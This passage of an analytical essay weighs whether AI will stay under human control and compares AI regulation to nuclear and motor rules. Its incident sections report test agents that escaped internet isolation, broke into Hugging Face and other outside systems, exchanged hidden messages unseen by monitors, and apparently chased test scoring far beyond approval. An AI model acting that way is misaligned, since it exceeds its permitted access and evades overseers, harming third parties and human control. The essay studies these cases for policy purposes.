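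Narayanan's research gives another reason to expect people to stay involved, at least for now. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He calls an agent reliable if it succeeds at the same tasks every time, copes with small changes, recognises its own failures, and fails in ways people can undo. He concludes that an agent can currently have any two of three properties, but not all three: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and doing high-stakes work.

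That is a good reason for a company to keep an operator today, but it is a weak basis for lasting control, because the limit is a shortcoming of the machine that developers are trying hard to fix. A company that trusts its agents more will pay fewer people to watch them.

### The reply from AI 2027

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disagrees with them mainly about where AI has to spread before it matters. In the group's scenario, the important users are the AI companies themselves, governments and armies. An AI company that uses its own model to do research needs no customers, no new laws and hardly any staff training, so most of the delays in the four stages don't apply.

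The two sides also read the evidence on ordinary adoption differently. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also mention a sepsis-prediction tool that did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. AI Futures Project answers that the most aggressive users set the pace, not the most cautious, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor cite another survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The dispute is about how often doctors change a treatment because of a chatbot, which none of these figures measures.

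AI 2027 agrees that control is useful while AI systems are roughly as capable as people, but expects it to fail later. It illustrates this with a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens: a good password protects ordinary people from criminals, but no password will help if the Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, wants their data. Spy agencies therefore check their employees' loyalty as well as securing their computers. The comparison assumes that future AI systems will be both hostile and vastly more capable than their guards, which is disputed. But it does show that a control's success against one kind of opponent, even over years, isn't evidence that it would work against another.

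Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled the danger out. The AI 2027 team replies that in early March 2020 some people dismissed a COVID pandemic because it, too, still depended on unproven assumptions. They are right that uncertainty about whether a risk is zero is no reason to act as if it were. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite do that. They want governments to build resilience, the ability to absorb many kinds of shock, which would help if the risk turned out to be real.

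A more recent critique on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts much of the argument about gradual change but denies that safety follows from it, since a technology can spread slowly and still be hard to control.

### What both sides accept

In November 2025, members of both groups published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists eleven points of agreement. The most important is that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", which they define as systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. If companies built and deployed such systems within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this would mean their view had failed.

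Much of the disagreement is about timing. The three AI 2027 authors who signed gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least fifty years. They think strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory alone, because a system would need long experience of the real world to reach it.

All five also agree that nobody has solved alignment, that tests often miss misalignment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose giving current systems independent control of data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. They want outside audits and whistleblower protection, and they think a rapid, secret improvement in AI capability would be dangerous. The AI 2027 team adds that alignment becomes essential as systems pass human ability, because it expects every other control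 to fail by then.

Parts of the statement soon became outdated. The authors wrote that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and couldn't work independently for long periods. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science by itself in early 2029. By autumn 2026, companies were selling agents that worked alone for hours, and AI systems had proved new mathematical results. Either strong AGI is closer than most of the signatories thought, or systems can do these things without it. Both possibilities are a problem for a view that relies on people staying in control.

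### Two predictions about human limits

Narayanan and Kapoor made one prediction specific enough to test, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They repeated it in the guide. The prediction matters because a system with far better foresight than its supervisors, or one that could talk them into anything, would be hard to keep in check.

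They expect this because forecasting has some error that no amount of thinking can remove. Suppose the available evidence gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning. Forecasters are usually scored on the squared difference between their probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so lower is better. If the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). A perfect forecaster, who says 60%, scores 0.24 on average. Someone who says 70% scores 0.25, so a superhuman machine can improve on that by only 0.01. In chess, by contrast, more calculation keeps producing better moves.

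But *q* depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose better evidence could split those elections into two equal groups, with the candidate having a 90% chance of winning in one and a 30% chance in the other. The best possible average score would then fall from 0.24 to 0.15. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better data lowers the limit, but they expect people with simple software to use new data about as well as an AI could. AI 2027 doubts this because every earlier limit on human forecasting turned out to be temporary. Since the 1980s, researchers have passed each apparent limit by finding unusually good forecasters, learning to combine their predictions and giving them better tools.

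Results so far don't settle whether AI will become meaningfully better than skilled people at predicting events such as wars and elections. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that people with outstanding forecasting records still beat the best language model in its continuing contest, ForecastBench, scoring 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better). It expected models to catch up in about late 2026 if the trend continued. But the contest also includes questions about share prices and the weather, so a win for AI wouldn't show that it was better at predicting wars or elections. A narrow win would also be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't be meaningfully better.

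Persuasion looks like a harder problem for people trying to keep a powerful AI in check. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford, found in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

The study did not directly test whether people can be persuaded to act against their own interests. Giving to charity costs money, but many donors are glad they gave, so it isn't clearly against their interests. Changing their opinion in a debate may do them no harm. A direct test would involve persuading people to do something they would regret, such as accepting a bad bet or handing over a password, and ethics committees would limit how far it could go. The study therefore doesn't refute the prediction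 as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, but it seriously weakens the reason behind it, that people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can do.

### Agents outside their limits

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, models in an internal test of hacking skills got past the controls meant to cut them off from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

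*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two independent research groups published findings on the same day as OpenAI. One was METR, which tests how much AI systems can do without help. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents were copies of the same software, unlike the willing helpers that a cult leader or dictator needed in earlier arguments.

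The damage was limited. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, a database and some internal passwords and keys, and that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it had shipped. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored. If so, the incident resembled the bottle factory example, with agents pursuing the goal of their test far beyond what anyone had approved.

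Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

Anthropic then found similar cases of its own. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* quotes the company's admission that its system had "gained unauthorized access" to real systems. According to Anadolu Agency, three Anthropic models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, and malicious software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 computers. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

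These cases show that agents can exceed their limits, but not how often they do. The best figures come from a simulation in which AISI tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's classifiers for hacking requests. The Next Web reported in September that the model carried out an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its instructions, in 29.2% of runs. The less capable GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. This fits the expected-harm reading of the coupling claim, because the stronger model was more able to do damage and also exceeded its limits more often. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and customers only get Astra with its classifiers.

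### Missing controls or failing ones?

Most security companies blamed people. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, a report on OpenAI's talk at a security conference, rejected the idea that the attack had happened too fast for anyone to stop, and called it a human failure to control the agents. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* took the same view in its title. Dubach gives a figure that supports them. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July. At ten seconds each, one person could read them all in about 49 hours, so a small team could have kept up while the attack was happening. (The recovered actions may be only part of what the agents did.)

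Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view would probably argue that a failure of the usual controls can't have caused the attack, because those controls were absent. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the models ran without the safeguards and automatic reviews that the company uses in its products. The same person would probably add that the remedies are ordinary, such as tighter permissions and someone assigned to read the logs.

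The people who worry most about AI saw the incident as a sign of greater danger. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the policy research institute IAPS, called it a "clear warning shot" and predicted more significant incidents. A columnist who had once thought it premature to write about AI as a threat to human survival changed his mind that summer. In DT Next's *Loss of control*, he wrote that models had gone rogue in ways they couldn't have six months earlier, and that he kept thinking about the arguments of Nate Soares, the president of MIRI.

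OpenAI also had time to prevent the attack. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had been exchanging hidden messages long before it happened. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS, 2026) describes missed warning signs and serious gaps in monitoring. Few organisations know more about AI than OpenAI. If it didn't read its own logs, a theory that relies on thousands of less expert companies reading theirs has to explain why they would.

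Newport is more sceptical of the whole story and thinks the AI companies' uncertain finances deserved more attention. He has a point that "rogue" suggests a rebellion, for which there is little evidence. But a system can break into someone else's computers without rebelling, and Hugging Face had to make the same repairs either way.

The attack's origin is the most awkward fact for Narayanan and Kapoor, who had written that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. The attack came mainly from a prototype that no customer had ever used. They could reasonably reply that a model with tools and a path to the internet is already deployed in every sense that matters. But then companies deploy their most capable models during testing, before products, customers or regulators can slow them down, so three of the four stages that were supposed to give people time come too late.

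### The pauses

Later events give some support to both sides. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Outside pressure was also growing. The New York Times' *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reported that more than 1,300 executives, researchers and engineers, many from the leading AI companies, had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI.

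On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around a restriction on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run. According to the Press Trust of India, the company then said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Days later, reports emerged that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

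The pauses are the best evidence for control from outside, because people were able to stop the machines without solving alignment first. The September incident is evidence against relying on that control, because the agent got past its limits two months after the Hugging Face incident, at a company that had strong reasons to be careful. The pauses also depended on the companies' own decisions, which cost them money and gave their competitors time to catch up. OpenAI itself will judge when to resume training, which it said it would do once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

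## What do comparisons with nuclear technology and electric motors imply for policy?

A company that pauses its own training also decides when to start again. Governments could take over that decision, but they would first have to settle what a law on AI should cover. If AI is like uranium, the law should control the technology and the materials that go into it, but if AI is like an electric motor, the law should cover only the machines people build around it.

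The motor comparison comes from a 2024 argument over California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). According to the Associated Press (Nguyễn, 2024), the bill would have required AI companies to test their systems and add safety measures so that nobody could use them to wipe out the state's electric grid or help build chemical weapons. The think tank Brookings notes that the bill covered only developers who train models with very large and costly amounts of computing power. The legislature passed it in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later but affirmed his support for its safety aims (Kohler and Klaus, 2024).

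### Motors in blenders and bombs

Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur who co-founded Coursera, opposed the bill. Writing in TIME, he pointed out that an electric motor can go into a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than its motor, because the benefit or harm almost always comes from the application. He wanted lawmakers to target particular harmful uses, and he praised federal guidance on fake product reviews and a US Senate bill against faked pornography.

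In an earlier letter to his readers, *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng worried that SB 1047 might make a developer liable if someone used its model to cause, for example, $500 million in damage. He argued that under a similar rule, motor makers would close down or make motors too small for most purposes, and people would lose dialysis machines along with guided bombs. He credited Narayanan and Kapoor with the underlying principle that safety is a property of applications, not models, just as nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor.

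Yet governments do control some electric motors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate their nuclear exports, restricts parts for motors specially designed to spin gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. This doesn't affect blender makers, because exporters can recognise a centrifuge motor by its technical features and it has hardly any other use. So Ng's rule has an exception for components that are recognisable and used mostly for dangerous purposes. A general-purpose AI model is a harder case, since the same model may sort job applications, summarise football matches and write exploits.

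### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a blender, that is usually the blender company rather than the motor maker, because the blender company knows that people will put their fingers in the jug and can fit a switch that stops the blade when the lid is off.

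Whether an AI model's developer or its users should guard against a dangerous behaviour depends on how many users share the problem. Suppose 2,000 firms use a model, its developer can remove the behaviour for $5 million, and each firm could guard against it separately for $10,000. If the behaviour matters to all 2,000 firms, they would spend $20 million in total, so the developer should fix it. If it matters only to 100 hospitals, they would spend $1 million, so the developer should leave it to them. The developer's fix is cheaper once more than 500 firms need it. But if the fix also costs each of the 2,000 firms $2,500 worth of useful work, its total cost rises to $10 million, and it is cheaper only if more than 1,000 firms need it.

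These figures are invented, but they show what to look for in a real case. A hospital knows its patients and can check an AI diagnosis against a scan. The developer can't do that, but before any customer uses a new model, it may learn from its own tests that the model can write exploits, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Testing motors, by contrast, would not teach a motor maker anything about bombs.

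The calculation also assumes that users want to prevent the harm. Someone building a guided bomb won't pay for precautions at any price, so someone else has to prevent the harm. Motor makers can leave that to governments, which can control the explosives and guidance system that a bomb also needs. A biological weapon likewise needs materials that other people can control, but an exploit needs little besides the model and a target.

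A developer that runs a model on its own computers also receives every request and can refuse one or close an account, whereas a motor maker loses contact with its product once it is sold. Ng replies that people keep finding ways round refusals, which is true, but a law can require reasonable precautions without requiring that they never fail. His comparison fits much better once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can no longer see or stop what anyone does with it. Ng treats this as a reason not to hold developers of open models responsible, but it is just as good a reason to examine a model before its release, while it can still be withheld.

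Making companies pay after the event also works poorly for very large harms. A firm worth $50 billion that might cause $500 billion in damage can lose only a tenth of that, so the threat of a lawsuit justifies only about a tenth of the precautions that the full damage would. Volunteers who publish a model have even less to lose, and many steamboat owners also had little to lose. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, therefore recommend controls in advance for harms too large for anyone to compensate. They note that for other harms, policymakers have often preferred taxes, fines or penalties after the event.

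### A component that does the designing

Ng defines a technology as a tool that people can apply in many ways, and an application as a specific implementation that meets a particular customer's needs. To turn a motor into a blender, an engineer has to design the blender and a factory has to build it, so a regulator can identify whom to inspect. An AI agent does much of that work itself. The user describes a need, and the agent chooses the tools, writes a program and runs it. There may be no equivalent of the blender company for a regulator to inspect, only the model's developer and the user.

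How much this matters depends on what surrounds the model. A motor in a blender can only turn the blade, and a model in a program that types up doctors' dictation is nearly as confined if it has no other tools. The same model with a web browser and broad permissions is much less like a component.

A defender of Ng could reasonably reply that tools and permissions are part of the application, so the law can govern those. But the rules would then have to cover what developers do with their own models, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't part of any product. Sastry and colleagues had warned in 2024 that severe risks could arise while a model was used only inside the company that made it. They also argued that rules on deployment would miss many copies of a model, because each copy needs relatively little computing power and could run almost anywhere.

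### Lessons from nuclear history

The nuclear comparison leads many researchers to propose controls on the technology itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for papers and reports in English, then checked their reference lists for more. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance, draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, and make recommendations. She excluded works that barely discussed a nuclear case and those that proposed only extending existing agreements to particular military uses of AI.

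She sorted the works by the problem they address:

- **The early years of a technology.** Grace studied Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret and found limited or ambiguous success. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that rivals would stay close behind even a very secret AI project. Its developers would therefore have little time for safety research if they left it until the end.
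- **Rivalry between states.** One proposal adapts mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. States would deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the necessary data centres. A mathematical model of such races suggests that work on safety could increase the risk, by encouraging states to deploy immature systems sooner.
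- **International institutions.** Many authors discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Most also stress that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.
- **Safety regulation within a country.** Some authors want AI developers to show in advance that certain risks are below a set level, as nuclear operators must. Others look to nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator of a plant responsible, limits the damages and requires insurance.

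The liability rule is closer to Ng's position than one might expect, because it protects a company that supplies a pump to a reactor. But a developer that runs its own model for customers looks more like the reactor's operator than the pump supplier.

Critics of the nuclear comparison say that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and it changes quickly and unpredictably. Governments also agree less about its dangers than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

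Hatz accepts these differences but finds that the comparison can be useful even if the technologies aren't closely similar. It can help people borrow concepts such as deterrence, identify policies that won't work, and discuss ambitious proposals seriously. In the late 1940s, for example, governments considered giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the American version, the Baruch Plan, because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead.

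Hatz's conclusion is sound for concepts, which people can borrow and then test. Warnings from nuclear history require the two cases to be more alike than she suggests. For example, the failure of the Baruch Plan is a lesson for AI only if today's rivals would resent a permanent disadvantage as the Soviet Union did, which is likely but has to be argued. Her choice of works also favours her finding, because someone who thought nuclear history had nothing to teach would have had little reason to write one. Comparing AI with nuclear technology can make a proposal discussable without making it suitable, so this use of the comparison has the fault Matthew Barnett complained of, that an analogy can persuade without evidence.

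Compliance is harder to check for AI models than it was for nuclear missiles. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. There is no comparable way to measure whether an AI model could do something harmful, and methods for examining a model's internal workings are not yet good enough to settle a dispute between experts.

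### Chips and uranium

Inspectors may be able to count the chips that trained a model even if they can't measure what the model will do. Most of the features below come from a paper by Sastry and colleagues that compares AI computing with uranium.

| Feature | Uranium | Computing for AI | Case for controlling the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Ore becomes yellowcake, then enriched uranium | Raw materials become chips, which train a model | Stronger, because each stage is slow, expensive and open to monitoring |
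| Measurement | Level of enrichment | Number and speed of operations | Stronger, because a rule can use a number |
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 makers of each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers | Only one company at some steps | Stronger, because there are few firms to watch |
| Detection | Gives off radiation | Chips give off none | Weaker, especially at borders |
| Range of uses | Fairly narrow | Very wide | Weaker, because controls could block more good uses |
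| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone with the weights can copy a model | Much weaker once the weights are public |
| Change over time | A bomb needs a roughly fixed amount | The same ability needs less computing each year | Weaker with every year that passes |

The two columns don't match exactly. Sastry and colleagues note that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it processes material (here, data) without being used up. Someone who smuggles a chip can use it to train one model after another.

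Rules on AI hardware can be narrow even though AI has many uses. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. Rules limited to very large collections of those chips would not affect phones, laptops or most research computers, and most of the burden would fall on a few companies. But giving a government more control over computing creates a danger of concentrated power.

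A more serious difference is that trained models can be copied. A bomb design is of little use without fissile material, but a trained model's weights are more like a finished bomb, since the expensive training is already done. Controls on chips do little to stop someone from downloading a published model and running it.

Falling training costs limit how long controls can work. Sastry and colleagues assume that a leading chip can do 990 trillion operations a second, that developers get about 30% of that in practice, and that an hour on the chip costs about $5.60. At those rates, 10²⁶ operations would have cost roughly $520 million in early 2024. If the cost of building an equally capable model then halved every year, it would fall to about $16 million after five years and $500,000 after ten. A group with a budget of *B* would have to wait for log₂(*C*/*B*) halvings to afford a model that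 first cost *C*, so a group with $1 million would wait about nine years. If the cost halved every six months, the wait would be about four and a half years.

The rate is an assumption, and nobody knows how long costs will keep falling. But the most capable models of any year are likely to need enormous data centres, so a regulator who monitors those can see new abilities early and give defenders time to prepare. Controls also encourage evasion. By 2024, American limits on exporting AI chips to China had led to smuggling and the use of rented computers abroad.

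Sastry and colleagues find it striking that there has been no nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years, and they give the nuclear control system some of the credit. That seems fair, though North Korea still built a bomb, partly through illegal supply networks. The record is also better evidence for controlling a material that terrorists can't copy than for controlling one step in making something that can be copied, such as an AI model.

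### Electricity in war

Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that electricity, a general-purpose technology, had broad, slow and partly indirect military effects. French forces used searchlights during the siege of Paris in 1870–71. Warships later fired their guns electrically, and by 1914 navies depended on wireless. Electric motors also let factories produce more weapons. But electricity didn't have its full effect on manufacturing until the 1920s, about fifty years after the first industrial generators, and radar became important only in the Second World War.

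Ding and Dafoe compare Russia with Britain to show why a few electrical inventions weren't enough. Russia had advanced electric mines, but it lacked electrical companies and trained workers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, its army had few telephones and was poor at encrypting messages, so the Germans could read its marching orders. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, which needed a narrower group of specialists. This suggests that poverty and bad organisation don't fully explain Russia's electrical weakness, though one case can't prove a general rule.

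If AI follows the same course as electricity, a treaty modelled on nuclear arms control would miss most of its military effect, because a government can't ban every improvement in supply, communications and factory work the way it can count missiles. Ng could reasonably cite this in support of regulating particular weapons. But Ding and Dafoe also found that early observers couldn't foresee how electricity would change war, so regulators who deal only with known applications of AI will often be late.

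Ding and Dafoe thought that AI's greatest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That may still be right for armies as a whole, but some effects have come much sooner. By 2026, AI models were already finding and exploiting large numbers of software flaws. Ding and Dafoe also warn that some AI systems, unlike electricity, can act autonomously, for example by choosing targets.

### The law in late 2026

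Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests that both comparisons can be right, likening AI to nuclear technology in its most extreme risks and to the Industrial Revolution in its effects on work. Ordinary uses would need standards, audits and liability, while extreme ones would need limits on capability, staged release and ways to shut systems down. This division is sensible, but the same model can have both kinds of use, so a government that takes this approach will need rules for models as well as uses.

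The European Union's AI Act regulates both models and their uses. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and give information to companies that build on them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents. For high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, companies must manage risks and provide for human oversight, but the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The rules for models therefore apply first, which is the opposite of what Ng recommended for California.

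Three American states now have laws on the most powerful AI models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, while Illinois also requires independent audits.

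| Rule | What it applies to | Closer comparison |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | The model, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Nuclear, for the threshold |
| EU duties on high-risk uses | Uses such as hiring and credit | Motor |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Nuclear, but with much lighter controls |
| New York's RAISE Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations, including use inside the company | Nuclear, but with much lighter controls |
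| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of the most powerful models | Nuclear, with audits in place of inspectors |
| New York's chatbot law for minors | How chatbots treat children | Motor |

New York's RAISE Act bears only a limited resemblance to nuclear regulation. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that buying an ordinary AI application doesn't make a business subject to the developer rules, much as a rule for motor makers wouldn't cover a company that buys motors for its blenders. The Act's heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework that covers how they protect model weights. But the Act mainly requires companies to publish and report information, whereas an enrichment plant needs a licence and is inspected. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) gives the maximum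 penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is less than 0.6% of annual revenue for any developer with the heavier duties.

These laws avoid much of what Ng objected to in SB 1047, because a duty to report an incident is much easier to meet than a duty to ensure that nobody misuses a model. But they may also do less to prevent harm. If the Hugging Face attack had counted as a critical incident under New York's rule, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it after discovering its own role, so the report could have come ten days after the attack ended.

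The most useful part of the RAISE Act may be its requirement that large developers send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This duty has no counterpart for motors, since an AI agent can do damage before it is sold and a motor in storage does nothing. The summaries are more like the records a nuclear plant keeps of its material, though their value will depend on whether officials can check them.

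The 10²⁶ threshold can also miss small, specialised models that are dangerous. An American executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports from developers of general models at the same threshold, but lowered it to 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less computation than that to train. New York's law has no lower threshold for biology, so a specialised model could help someone design a pathogen and still be a thousand times below the threshold. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such thresholds at least once a year, and they accept that small, dangerous models will need other kinds of regulation.

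Congress could still override the state laws. In June 2026, GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* described a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passed it in that form, the rules on powerful models would be the most likely to be suspended, while New York's chatbot law would be more likely to survive because it regulates how AI is used.
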